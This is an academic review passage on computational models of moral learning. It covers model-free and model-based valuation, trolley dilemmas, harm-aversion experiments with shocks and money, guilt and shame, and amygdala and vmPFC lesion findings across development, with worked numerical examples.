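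Model-based choice is more flexible, but the work it takes grows quickly with the number of possible acts and results. People seem to use both methods, and researchers often describe the mixture as

Q(a) = ω·Q_MB(a) + (1 − ω)·Q_MF(a)

where ω is 1 for a purely model-based chooser and 0 for a purely model-free one.

### Why a push seems worse than a switch

Cushman uses model-free learning to explain why a traveller tips out of habit, and applies the same idea to the trolley problem. People learn from childhood that pushing somebody usually leads to tears or punishment, so pushing acquires a negative model-free value. Flipping a switch has no such history. A model-based calculation favours both acts because each saves five people and kills one, but only pushing also has a negative model-free value.

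Some of the best evidence for this idea comes from harm that people know is fake. Cushman and his colleagues asked volunteers to perform acts such as hitting a false leg, made of plastic pipe, with a hammer. The volunteers' blood vessels narrowed, which is a sign of aversion, and narrowed more than when people watched someone else perform the same act. A watcher can imagine a broken shin as vividly as the person holding the hammer, so the extra reaction probably comes from performing the act rather than from expecting an injury.

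Few people have ever pushed someone off a bridge, so the theory has to explain how an act can acquire a negative value without practice. Crockett (2013) suggests in *Models of morality* that people may learn model-free values by watching others, or that the model-based system may simulate an act's consequences and train the model-free system on the simulated result. Parents could start this second process by telling a child what happens when you push people.

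Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley involves physical contact, and it makes his death the means of saving five people. If a switch instead diverts the trolley onto a side track where he happens to be standing, there is no contact and his death is a side effect. Crockett separates these two differences with an intermediate case, in which a switch opens a trapdoor under the man on the footbridge, so that he falls and his body stops the trolley. People find this more acceptable than pushing him, although his death is still the means of saving the five, but less acceptable than diverting the trolley, although both use a switch.

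Learned values can explain why pushing seems worse than using the trapdoor, but not why using the trapdoor seems worse than diverting the trolley, since the trapdoor and the diversion both require only a switch. Crockett therefore adds a third, Pavlovian system, which produces fixed reflexes of approach and withdrawal. She proposes that this system also interrupts people's reasoning about the consequences of an act. When they reach a horrible outcome, they give less weight to that outcome and everything that would follow from it, which she calls pruning.

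In an invented example, saving five people is worth +5, killing one is worth −1, and pruning removes 80% of the weight of whatever it affects. On the side track, pruning affects only the man's death, which shrinks to −0.2. With the trapdoor, the five survive only because he dies, so their survival lies further along the same branch and shrinks too. If pushing has a learned value of −6 and ω is 0.5, the results are:

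| Case | Learned value of the act | Outcomes before pruning | Outcomes after pruning | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −6 | +4 | +0.8 | −2.6 |
| Trapdoor | 0 | +4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Side track | 0 | +4 | +4.8 | +2.4 |

The combined values have the same order as people's judgements, but only if the five survivors are treated as a gain. If people instead count only deaths, the trapdoor and the side track both have a value of −1 before pruning and −0.2 afterwards, so they no longer differ. Experimenters could test this by describing the same dilemma to one group in terms of lives saved and to another in terms of deaths.

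Cushman has a different explanation that avoids this problem. A person who uses the trapdoor has to adopt "harm this man" as a step in the plan, while a person who diverts the trolley doesn't. If model-free learning can attach values to steps in a plan as well as to movements, harming someone would have a negative value even as a step towards something good. Cushman also predicts that pushing a man with your hands should seem worse than pushing him with your backside, because people rarely hurt each other with their backsides. Testing this would help separate Cushman's explanation from theories based on physical force or contact, which predict no difference.

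### Learning to spare a stranger

Trolley dilemmas show people's moral judgments but not how they learned to make them. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) studied this learning in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. They recruited 41 healthy adults and analysed 9,792 choices from 36 of them. Participants tried to avoid painful shocks for themselves in half of the trials and for a stranger in the other half. Each participant had waved to the stranger from the other side of a door, both wearing gloves to hide their identities, but the two never met.

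Each trial had two stages. A participant first chose between two pictures, one of which usually led to a blue zone and the other to a yellow zone. About 30% of the time, the choice led to the other zone instead. The participant then chose between two more pictures in that zone and saw a symbol for a shock or for no shock. The chance of a shock from each of these pictures drifted during the experiment, so participants had to keep learning. Nobody received shocks during the scan, but participants knew that afterwards they and the stranger would each receive 10% of the shocks they had accumulated.

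The unusual trials separate the two kinds of learning. Suppose picture X usually leads to blue and picture Y to yellow. A participant chooses X, ends up in yellow by chance and gets a shock. A model-free learner becomes less willing to choose X. A model-based learner concludes that yellow is dangerous and becomes more willing to choose X, because Y usually leads to yellow.

For example, suppose an outcome without a shock is worth 1, a shock is worth 0, every value starts at 0.5, and α is 0.4. For simplicity, each zone has a single value. After the shock, yellow's value falls to 0.5 + 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.3. The model-based value of X is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.44, and that of Y is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36.

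| | Picture X | Picture Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free value | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Model-based value | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Combined, with ω = 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Combined, with ω = 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The last two rows use the average weights that Lockwood and colleagues found, 0.55 when people chose for themselves and 0.45 when they chose for the stranger. The difference was statistically significant but modest. The six parameters of the best-fitting model were separate learning rates for pain and for its absence, a measure of how consistent choices were, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and two values of ω. With a β of 5 in the formula for choice probabilities, the participant in the example would choose X again 44% of the time for herself and 41% for the stranger.

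A simpler analysis, which looked only at whether participants repeated their first choice, also found that they were more model-free for the stranger, but no less model-based. A single ω can't represent this, because increasing the weight on one system reduces the weight on the other. The extra model-free behaviour came from trials that ended in pain. Participants abandoned a choice more often after it had hurt the stranger than after it had hurt them, but after a painless trial the recipient made no reliable difference.

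Indifference is unlikely to explain this pattern, because someone who wasn't paying attention to the stranger would respond less to the stranger's shocks, not more. Participants also took equally long to choose for both recipients and rated the two kinds of shock as about equally unpleasant. The task didn't reward one strategy over the other, since purely model-free and purely model-based agents received similar numbers of shocks in simulations.

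Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may avoid harmful acts automatically because avoiding harm to others matters so much in social life. They also point out that other people's preferences are hard to model, but this doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the layout of the zones worked the same way for both recipients and the stranger presumably just wanted fewer shocks. People might also just feel they should do something different after hurting someone. They would then switch after every shock to the stranger, as a model-free learner tends to, without having learned a value for the picture. Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to the stranger's pain might require a model slightly more complex than a purely model-free one.

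### What the brain scans and questionnaires add

Activity in the ventral striatum tracked the prediction error similarly for both recipients. Activity in a cluster extending from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain that also helps process pain, into the neighbouring caudate rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the participant unexpectedly escaped one. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, at the lower front of the brain's inner surface, was more active when participants repeated a choice that had just spared the stranger. This effect was larger in people whose choices for the stranger were especially model-free. When participants gave up a choice that had just spared the stranger, the region's activity was more closely coupled with that of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe.

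These results don't test the circuit that Blair proposed. The amygdala wasn't among the regions that Lockwood and colleagues chose in advance for closer examination. The ventral striatum result fits the earlier evidence that the region also tracks errors about other people's outcomes.

The questionnaires gave mixed support to the explanation of the trolley puzzle. The more firmly participants rejected harming one person to help several, the more model-free their learning for the stranger tended to be (a correlation of 0.37), as Cushman and Crockett would expect. Participants also judged 23 violent acts that varied in how much suffering they would cause and how unpleasant they would feel to perform. If model-free learning makes acts themselves feel bad, the more model-free participants should have cared more about how the acts would feel to perform. Instead, several measures of model-free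 learning were associated with greater concern about the victim's suffering, and none was reliably related to concern about how the act would feel.

Lockwood and colleagues reply that model-free learners respond directly to recent outcomes, so someone who is very sensitive to harm might score highly on both measures. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a link with either kind of sensitivity would support it. The analyses were also exploratory, and 36 people is a small sample for correlations of this size.

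### What a stranger's pain is worth

Participants in Lockwood's task had to learn which choices were harmful but had nothing to gain from harming anyone. Crockett and colleagues ran other experiments that required no learning but tempted participants with money. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* describes their task, in which a "Decider" chooses between different amounts of money and different numbers of shocks. The money always goes to the Decider, but the shocks go to the Decider in some trials and to an anonymous "Receiver" in others.

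In a recent version, described in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, the researchers first adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold. They promised to keep the choices confidential, so participants had little reason to try to look generous. They also said that they would carry out one randomly chosen trial at the end, so any choice could turn out to be the real one.

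*How peer influence shapes value computation in moral decision-making* gives the simplest form of the model:

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

Δm is the extra money from the more harmful option, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and ΔV is how much more the Decider values that option than the other. The harm-aversion parameter, κ, runs from 0 to 1. A Decider with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a profit, while one with a κ close to 1 won't accept even one more shock for a very large sum.

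Suppose the harmful option brings 10 more units of money and five more shocks. The article created two imaginary participants, a considerate one with a κ of 0.8 and a selfish one with a κ of 0.2. For the considerate one,

ΔV = 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 − 4 = −2

so she turns the money down. For the selfish one, ΔV is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = +7, and he takes it.

Setting ΔV to zero gives the price at which a Decider would accept one more shock, κ/(1 − κ). The considerate participant wants 4 units of money for each shock, and the selfish one only 0.25. A κ of 0.99 raises the price to 99, and only a κ of exactly 1 could represent, in this equation, an act that someone wouldn't do at any price. The price also depends on the unit of money, so the same preferences would give a different κ if the experimenter counted pennies instead of pounds.

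Crockett and colleagues found that the best model had separate harm-aversion parameters for oneself and for others. People often demand more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves, a pattern known as hyperaltruism. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version of the task with imaginary shocks and money. Participants chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks were for a stranger and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves. These percentages depend on the amounts of money offered, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

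People may be hyperaltruistic because they particularly dislike making money from somebody else's pain, not because they consider a stranger's pain worse than their own. Lockwood's participants, who couldn't profit from the shocks, rated their own pain and a stranger's about equally. Disliking such profit would be closer to guilt than to sympathy. An experimenter could test this explanation by having the profit go to a third person.

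### Refusing to add pain and refusing to remove it

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* uses a more detailed version of the model that includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In each trial, the Decider starts with a default option and can switch to an alternative. The model multiplies any loss from switching, whether less money or more shocks, by a number λ. It correctly predicted 84% of choices in one study and 85% in another.

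Loss aversion can make a person's moral preferences look inconsistent. Take a woman with a κ of 0.5 and a λ of 2. In one trial, switching brings her 8 more units of money but gives the Receiver five more shocks:

ΔV = 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 4 − 5 = −1

She keeps the default and spares the Receiver. In another trial, the same two options have changed places, so that switching costs her 8 units and removes five shocks:

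ΔV = −0.5 × 2 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = −8 + 2.5 = −5.5

She keeps the default again, but this time the Receiver gets the extra shocks. Without loss aversion, she would choose the harmful option both times.

This resembles the common view that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which Cushman explains differently. In his account, model-free learning attaches bad values to actions but not to inaction, because nobody can store a value for everything they might have failed to do. Both explanations could be right. They would predict different choices if people had to press a button to keep the default, since loss aversion depends on what changes, while Cushman's explanation depends on who acts. The default has this effect only if people see it as their starting point, which may be why *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* estimates κ separately for trials about gaining money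 and trials about losing it.

The harm-aversion equation can also add another person's pain to the outcome, r, of a learning model: r = (1 − κ) × money − κ × shocks. A learner with this r would come to avoid profitable acts that hurt people. But κ only summarizes a person's choices, and fitting it doesn't explain how a child's κ rises above zero.

### Guilt, shame and shared blame

People try both to avoid harming others and to make up for harm they have done, and a model of moral emotion should account for both. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the Liu Chao Lab's experiment, mentioned earlier, on how guilt and shame lead to compensation.

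The researchers recruited 49 students and analysed data from 42. Each played with three supposed fellow students, who were really working for the researchers. All four saw a picture of dots and had to say whether there were more or fewer than 20. There were always exactly 20, so the researchers could choose when to tell participants they were wrong. If anyone made a mistake, a fifth student would supposedly receive a shock. The participant then divided 10 tokens, worth 5 yuan in total, between the victim and themselves. The victim didn't exist, but nobody expressed doubts in the interview afterwards.

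The shock had four levels of severity, and between one and four players could be wrong. When fewer players were wrong, each of them bore more responsibility. After the game, participants recalled how much guilt and shame they had felt in each situation. The table gives the size of each effect in the regression.

| | Guilt | Shame |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a more severe shock | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Effect of greater responsibility | 0.57 | 0.93 |

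Guilt therefore depended more on how badly the victim was hurt, and shame more on how clearly the participant was to blame. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this from theories that guilt makes people repair harm to others they value, while shame protects their reputation. Participants felt the two emotions about equally strongly on average. Both went with higher compensation, but guilt had about twice the effect (0.22 compared with 0.10).

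Zhu and colleagues then compared eight equations for the number of tokens people gave. In the winner, the value of giving D tokens is

U(D) = −|c·H/W + b − D|

H is the severity of the shock, W is the number of wrongdoers, c is how strongly the person responds to their share of the harm, and b is a fixed amount they give regardless. The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, so the person dislikes giving too much as well as too little. Suppose c is 1.5 and b is 2. After a shock of severity 4, someone who is solely to blame wants to give 1.5 × 4 + 2 = 8 tokens. If all four players were wrong, each wants to give 1.5 × 4/4 + 2 = 3.5 tokens.

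Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It can benefit the victim here, even though it usually sounds harmful. If all four wrongdoers follow the equation, the victim gets 14 tokens instead of 8, because the wrongdoers divide the harm between them but each adds the basic amount.

The model predicted 31% of choices exactly, compared with 9% for random guessing among the 11 possible amounts. In the scans, activity in the striatum and the posterior insula fell as each wrongdoer's share of the harm increased. No region responded reliably to the severity of the shock alone.

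eLife published the reviewers' comments alongside the article by Zhu and colleagues. The reviewers thought highly of the experiment, but they had several reservations:

- Participants rated their emotions from memory, after making all their decisions. Zhu and colleagues agreed that this was less precise, but said that asking during the game might have changed how people behaved.
- The winning equation contains no self-interest, which is strange for a model of people giving away money. Zhu and colleagues replied that 5 yuan is a small sum and an electric shock a serious harm.
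- The absence of a brain response to harm alone doesn't show that the brain doesn't represent it. The authors toned down this claim.
- One reviewer worried that the authors had used the same data to select brain regions and to test them. When they repeated the analysis with separate data, two significant effects became marginal, with p-values rising from 0.012 to 0.053 and from 0.044 to 0.062.

The reply about self-interest is plausible, and it limits what we can learn from the equation. People clearly trade money against pain in Crockett's experiments, where money matters more to the design. With a larger endowment, we might well have to put a term for self-interest back in the equation.

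A bigger limitation is that the equation includes neither guilt nor shame. It predicts tokens directly from harm and blame, and the link with the two emotions comes from separate regressions. People with a higher c did convert both guilt and shame into more compensation, but c could also reflect sympathy or a belief in fairness. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that other emotions may contribute. The model also doesn't involve learning, because participants couldn't get better at an impossible task.

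### An amygdala lesion with the wrong effect

In 2022, Jack van Honk and colleagues reported that people with damage to the basolateral amygdala made fewer utilitarian judgements in moral dilemmas, meaning they were less willing to harm one person to save several. A popular account of these dilemmas predicts the opposite. It holds that the amygdala produces a feeling that harming people is wrong, while the cortex counts the lives, so damage to the amygdala should weaken the feeling and make people more utilitarian.

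The result is less surprising if the basolateral amygdala contributes to model-based choice. Kazama and Bachevalier's lesioned monkeys kept choosing objects whose food had become less desirable. They had trouble using the current value of an outcome, V(s), which a model-based learner needs. A person with the same difficulty might know that five people will live but give their survival too little weight, so the learned aversion to pushing would determine the choice.

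If the central nucleus is intact, it could also still produce a bodily reaction to the thought of harming someone. The patients would then have lost part of the system that weighs outcomes but kept an automatic response. This is almost the reverse of the view that an emotional amygdala opposes a calculating cortex. That view is even harder to defend because vmPFC damage shifts judgement in the opposite direction.

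But fewer utilitarian judgements could also mean the patients had become more averse to harm. These explanations predict different responses as the number of lives saved increases. In an invented example, pushing a man has a value of m × (lives saved − 1) − A, where m is the weight on outcomes and A is the aversion to pushing. Normally m is 1 and A is 6. The table compares doubling A with reducing m to 0.1.

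| People saved | No damage | Stronger aversion | Less weight on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | −3 | −5.1 |
| 20 | +13 | +7 | −4.1 |

A patient with a stronger aversion and a patient who gives outcomes less weight both refuse to push when it would save ten people. When it would save 20, only the patient with the stronger aversion agrees. Dilemmas with a wide range of numbers of people saved could therefore distinguish the two.

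The finding is also a problem for Blair's theory. If the basolateral amygdala learns that hurting people is bad, damage to it should leave people less averse to harming others, somewhat as in psychopathy. Blair could reply that other regions can learn the aversion when the damage comes early, much as Kazama and Bachevalier's monkeys still learned which objects hid food. But then the amygdala would be less necessary to moral learning than his model suggests. Damage confined to this part of the amygdala is rare, so researchers have few people in whom they can test these ideas.

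### Is learned feeling enough for moral judgement?

In 2017, Joshua Greene argued that moral intuitions acquired through ordinary learning are only as trustworthy as the experience and training behind them. Pushing people off bridges almost never saves anyone, so a normal upbringing makes the act feel terrible. It feels just as terrible in the footbridge dilemma, where pushing someone would save lives. Training can also go wrong, since a child whose community rewards contempt for outsiders will learn it as efficiently as other children learn kindness.

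The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic. He thinks affective learning is a sophisticated way of evaluating situations, because it picks up drawbacks, risks and benefits and corrects itself when its predictions fail. An experienced teacher may sense that a joke has hurt a pupil before she can explain how she knows, and she may well be right. Lockwood's participants kept adjusting as the dangers changed throughout the experiment. If Crockett is right that people can train their model-free values by imagining consequences, feelings can also improve without anyone getting hurt.

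Greene can reply that imagination doesn't solve the problem of bad training, because someone who has learned that outsiders' pain doesn't matter will imagine it as unimportant, and the rehearsal will strengthen the prejudice. This is a strong reply, but it applies equally to deliberate reasoning. The model-based equation uses V(s) but doesn't supply it, so a person who gives outsiders' suffering a value of zero will treat them badly even if every calculation is correct.

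A defender of Railton can also question whether intuition fails in the footbridge case. The dilemma asks people to assume that the man's body will definitely stop the trolley. Nobody standing on a real bridge could be sure of that, so a feeling that pushing him is wrong may be more sensible than a calculation based on that assumption. If the push had only a 10% chance of working, it would save half a life on average and almost certainly kill the man. This defence is weaker when people fully accept that the push would work and still condemn it.

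The philosopher Joshua May, whose review with colleagues appeared earlier, takes a rationalist view of the same neuroscience. He argues that moral judgement depends largely on reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious, and that the contrast between reason and emotion is misleading. The best argument for this view is that the supposedly emotional circuits do a great deal of inference. Even a model-free learner revises its expectations by comparing them with outcomes. People also distinguish intended harm from accidents, and means from side effects, which requires them to represent minds and plans. If van Honk's patients do have trouble weighing outcomes, part of the amygdala contributes to what most people would call reasoning.

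One objection is that May's notion of reasoning is too broad. If every revision of an expectation counts as reasoning, a rat that learns to fear a tone is reasoning too, and the rationalist no longer disagrees with anyone who thinks that moral judgement comes from conditioned feelings. May can answer that the important inferences are about intentions and consequences, and that no simple conditioning model makes them. Those who emphasise affect can accept this and still point out that inference alone doesn't make any consequence matter to a person, who could work out exactly who will suffer from an act and not care.

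Judith Smetana's experiment suggests how inference and affective learning fit together. Her participants had never done "dool" or seen anyone do it, so they can't have gradually learned to value it negatively. They inferred that it was wrong because it made someone cry, but this inference depended on already regarding crying as bad. They could have come to regard it that way through affective learning. To find out whether such learning is necessary, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people who have never found other people's distress unpleasant, and check whether they still judge dool to be wrong when no rule forbids it.

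## How care-based judgement develops from childhood

When an unfamiliar act makes someone cry, adults can infer that it is wrong, but they have had years to learn that crying is bad. Studies of children can show when that learning happens and which parts of the brain it needs.

### What young children already judge

If Blair is right that children separate moral from conventional transgressions at 39 months, a model should be able to learn the distinction from about three years of experience. *Cultivating conscience*, a review of treatments for antisocial behaviour in young people, also reports that children of three and four judge hitting another child to be wrong across different situations. The delta rule can learn most of an expectation from ten cries, so the short period isn't a problem for it. Children's interview answers are harder to simulate, because a child who says that hitting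 would still be wrong if no rule forbade it has to imagine a world without the rule. The amygdala networks have no mechanism for imagining situations.

Some psychologists think moral evaluation starts much earlier. In a 2007 experiment, babies of six to ten months watched a shape with eyes try to climb a hill while another shape helped it up or pushed it down, and most later reached for the helper. If this showed moral evaluation, it would be hard to explain with Blair's theory, since babies that young have had little chance to learn by hurting anyone. But Heyes points out in *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019) that the helper appeared with a cheerful bouncing movement and the hinderer with a collision, so the babies may have preferred the bouncing. Other laboratories have found the preference in only 37% of their experiments. A model of moral development doesn't yet need to reproduce this preference.

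Judgement keeps changing after the age of three. *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity* describes a study of 130 Chinese children, in which five-year-olds scored higher than four-year-olds on sensitivity to care, fairness, authority and sanctity. Children who understood other people's beliefs better also had higher scores. Empathy statistically accounted for part of this link at four and all of it at five. Understanding minds may help a child predict who will be hurt, and empathy may make her care about it. However, the researchers tested each child only once, so the results can't show which ability develops first or whether one causes the other.

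Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016), in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, propose that even simple judgements about harm depend on emotional arousal, theory of mind and inhibitory control. For example, when a boy trips and knocks over his friend, an onlooker may need inhibitory control to hold back her reaction to the friend's tears long enough to consider that the boy didn't mean it. Of these three, the amygdala networks simulate only emotional arousal.

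### The amygdala and vmPFC from age four to adulthood

Decety, Michalska and Kinzler (2011), in *The Contribution of Emotion and Cognition to Moral Sensitivity*, studied 126 people aged 4 to 37 and scanned 102 of them. Participants watched 2.2-second clips of someone hurting a person or breaking an object, on purpose or by accident. The clips didn't show faces, so participants had to work out from the scene that a victim would be in pain.

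Participants of all ages were about equally good at saying whether an act was intentional, and were right 86.7% of the time. They all rated intentional harm as more wrong than accidental harm, and this difference didn't change reliably with age. But older participants saw a bigger difference in meanness between someone who hurt a person on purpose and someone who did it by accident. They were also less willing to punish people who deliberately broke objects than people who deliberately hurt someone.

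Decety and colleagues also compared brain responses to intentional and accidental harm to people. The difference in amygdala activity shrank with age (a correlation of −0.39), falling quickly during childhood and levelling off in late adolescence, while the difference in vmPFC activity grew (0.25). In children aged four to seven, the vmPFC was coupled with the periaqueductal grey, a region deep in the brainstem. In those aged eight to twelve, it was coupled with the left amygdala, and in teenagers and adults with the amygdala on both sides.

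These effects are modest. Age accounts for about 15% of the variation in the amygdala's response and 6% in the vmPFC's. The study also compared people of different ages rather than scanning the same children repeatedly, so it doesn't show how any one child's brain changes.

If the results hold, the fall in amygdala response with age is hard to explain with models in which the amygdala stores an aversion. Adults have seen more people get hurt than children have, so their learned aversion should be at least as strong. The vmPFC may restrain the amygdala more as people grow up, which fits the closer coupling between the two regions. But if regulation were getting stronger, we would expect participants to report feeling less upset when a person was hurt, and their ratings didn't fall reliably with age.

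The associability account could also explain the decline. If the amygdala tracks how much there is left to learn about a situation, its response should weaken as people become familiar with what violence does to its victims. Researchers could test this by teaching adults about invented acts, as Smetana did with "dool", and scanning them as they learn what the acts do. If the associability account is right, the adults' amygdalas should respond strongly again at first, whereas if stronger regulation explains the decline, their response should stay low.

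### Fearful children and their parents

Children raised the same way don't all develop the same conscience. The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has linked conscience to fearful temperament and parenting. The learning models can represent temperament as ρ, the strength of a child's response to an outcome, and parenting as the outcomes the child receives.

Suppose a toy is worth 0.5 to each of two children, and a mild scolding has a strength of 0.4. A fearful child with a ρ of 2 eventually learns to expect 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of unpleasantness and leaves the toy alone. A fearless child with a ρ of 0.5 expects only 0.2 and takes it. The fearless child's parents would have to scold 2.5 times as harshly just to make him indifferent. They might do better with something that doesn't depend on fear, such as his pleasure when they praise him for sharing.

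This covers only fear of a parent. A child could be fearless about scoldings and still hate to see his sister cry, so a model needs one ρ for threats and another for distress. The second is the one relevant to Wootton's finding that parenting which encourages empathy made little difference in children with callous traits. To connect temperament with care, researchers would need to measure both ρs in the same children, before the children have learned much about right and wrong.

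### Frontal damage in infancy

Injuries in infancy can show whether moral learning needs the prefrontal cortex. Neurologists at the University of Iowa studied a woman and a man who had suffered frontal damage as infants. A vehicle had run over the woman at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the man at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally.

The girl seemed to recover within days. Nobody noticed a problem until she was three, when she largely failed to respond to punishment. She later stole, lied, attacked people and moved through several treatment centres. The boy had only mild difficulties in his early school years, but his behaviour got much worse after he left school. He also lied, stole and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt or remorse. Their intelligence was normal, but when they discussed moral dilemmas as adults,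 they thought mostly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds often do.

Adults who injure the same region don't usually become like this. May and colleagues say these patients aren't callous or remorseless, though they struggle with everyday decisions. *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (Williams, Wood and colleagues, 2020) cites two studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. This is surprising because young brains often recover well. For example, children who lose the left hemisphere's language areas in infancy can end up with fairly mild language problems.

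The two Iowa patients had normal skin responses to a sudden loud noise. But in a card game with risky and safe decks, they never developed the skin response that healthy players come to show before choosing a risky card. This suggests that they had trouble learning to anticipate unpleasant events, not reacting to them. Their condition looks different from psychopathy as Blair describes it, in which the reaction to distress is weak from the start. The comparison would be more convincing if the experimenters had used someone's crying instead of a noise.

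Two patients are weak evidence, especially as the man's damage was only on the right side and extended well beyond the vmPFC. Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, therefore studied a group of patients who had damaged the vmPFC while growing up. They compared them with people who had damaged it as adults and people with early damage elsewhere in the brain. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), participants read 50 scenarios and said whether they would perform the act described. Some acts were plainly selfish, such as harming an annoying boss. Others were minor wrongs that helped people, such as lying to protect someone from injury, and a third kind posed severe dilemmas, such as smothering a crying baby to save a group.

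Patients with early vmPFC damage approved of selfish acts more often than any other group. Approval was highest among those injured before the age of five, followed by those injured between eight and seventeen. People injured between thirty and sixty rarely approved, much like healthy people. In the severe dilemmas, vmPFC patients endorsed the harmful act more often than the comparison groups.

The University of Iowa researchers conclude that the patients with early damage appreciate other people's welfare, since they nearly always approved of small wrongs that protected others, but give it too little weight against their own interests. That is possible, but a participant gives up nothing by approving of a lie that saves somebody. It would be a better test to ask the patients to give up real money to spare a stranger pain, as Crockett's participants did.

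### What a network would have to do

Taber-Thomas and colleagues' results make more sense if the vmPFC helps other brain regions learn an aversion to selfish acts than if it stores the aversion itself. If the vmPFC stored the aversion, destroying the vmPFC at any age should remove it. Other regions, however, could retain what they had learned after the vmPFC was gone. In the University of Iowa's example, a child who grabs a toy gets an unpleasant response from the other child and perhaps from a parent, and the vmPFC enables her to learn from it.

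To see what each possibility predicts, let C be the aversion to a selfish act that a person has stored outside the vmPFC. C starts at zero, and each year with a healthy vmPFC moves it 10% of the remaining distance towards 1. Injury to the vmPFC stops further learning and leaves C at its current value. The act brings a gain of 0.5, and the usual formula with a β of 5 gives the chance that the person approves of it. In the last column, the vmPFC itself stores the aversion, so damage reduces it to zero.

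| Age at injury | Approval if the vmPFC teaches other regions | Approval if the vmPFC is the store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 92% |
| 40 | 8% | 92% |

Only the teaching account predicts the gradual decline the researchers found. It can also explain why adult injury still changes answers to the severe dilemmas. Few people have a stored answer about smothering a baby, so they must weigh the options on the spot. Williams and colleagues suggest that damage at any age disrupts this weighing.

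Another possible explanation is that early damage is worse because it affects more of the brain, rather than because the child missed chances to learn. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that distant parts of the brain need a working vmPFC to develop normally. It cites a case in which an injury to the left prefrontal cortex at the age of seven was followed by abnormal blood flow on both sides. Treatment could help to distinguish between the two explanations. If the other regions are healthy but haven't had the chance to learn, a method that bypasses the vmPFC might still help. The woman injured at 15 months didn't benefit from programmes built around rewards and penalties, but these may depend on the circuit she had lost.

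The amygdala's role raises a similar question. Suppose the vmPFC learns from the amygdala's prediction V by the rule

W ← W + 0.05(V − W)

while the amygdala learns from a victim's distress at the faster rate of 0.2. After ten episodes V is 0.89 and W only 0.24, but after fifty W has reached 0.90. The vmPFC's response would therefore grow later than the amygdala's even if no part of the brain matured, and some of the change that Decety and colleagues observed in the vmPFC could simply be learning.

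If V stays at zero from birth, so does W, because the vmPFC has nothing to learn from. If the amygdala stops working in adulthood, W slowly falls back to zero, because under this rule a missing amygdala signal is the same as a prediction of no distress. The aversion survives only if the vmPFC stops learning when the signal is lost, a modelling choice that the modeller might not notice. Early amygdala damage is not always disastrous, since Kazama and Bachevalier's monkeys still learned which objects hid food.

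Modellers can simulate development by changing a network's learning rates with age or by controlling the order of its experiences. MONE does a little of both, because it learns about food before owners and its amygdala takes no part in the first stage. Plebe chose that order, though, and didn't compare it with any other. The fear model by Moustafa and colleagues simulates how vmPFC damage affects extinction, but not how it affects a growing child. The explanations for early injury remain verbal proposals. Modellers could test them by damaging copies of a network like MONE at different points in training, provided that the network could also store what it learned in a region outside the vmPFC.

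### Is the dislike of crying itself learned?

Blair assumes that healthy children find others' distress unpleasant without having to learn to. Newborns cry when they hear other babies cry, which seems to support him. But Heyes describes experiments in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at a six-month-old's cries than at a newborn's. An inborn concern for others should make newborns cry more at others' cries than at their own, and as much at an older baby's cries as at a newborn's. Heyes suggests that babies learn to associate the sound of crying with feeling bad because they hear themselves cry whenever they feel bad.

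In an invented example, a baby's own cry has acquired an unpleasantness of 0.8, and other cries affect her in proportion to how similar they sound to it. If another newborn's cry is 90% similar and a six-month-old's is 50% similar, her reaction is 0.80 to her own cry, 0.72 to the newborn's and 0.40 to the six-month-old's, which is the order the experimenters found.

The reinforcer in Morén's network could originate in a baby's own pain or hunger. It would then spread to the sound of her own crying, to the crying of others, and finally to the acts that make others cry. PVLV could pass value along this chain, but Morén's network couldn't.

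However, an aversion that children learn should also be easy to lose. A toddler often hears others cry when nothing is wrong with her, and each time the delta rule would weaken the association between crying and her own distress. Heyes cites an experiment by Englis and colleagues in which people saw someone else smile while they themselves grimaced, or the reverse, 16 times. They were later more likely than others to grimace at a smile or smile at a grimace. If 16 trials can change people's responses, years of hearing a sibling cry should have some effect too. Perhaps children's own crying keeps renewing the association, or perhaps Blair is right that part of it is inborn.

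### Learning from other people

Heyes also distinguishes learning *about* people from learning *from* them. A girl who discovers that hitting makes her playmates cry learns about them, and she could learn the same thing even if they had no moral views. But if her father winces when she grabs a toy, she learns from him, because he winces only if he already thinks that grabbing is wrong. He doesn't have to intend to teach her. Heyes describes norms as leaking out through such reactions, and what children learn this way can change as it passes down the generations.

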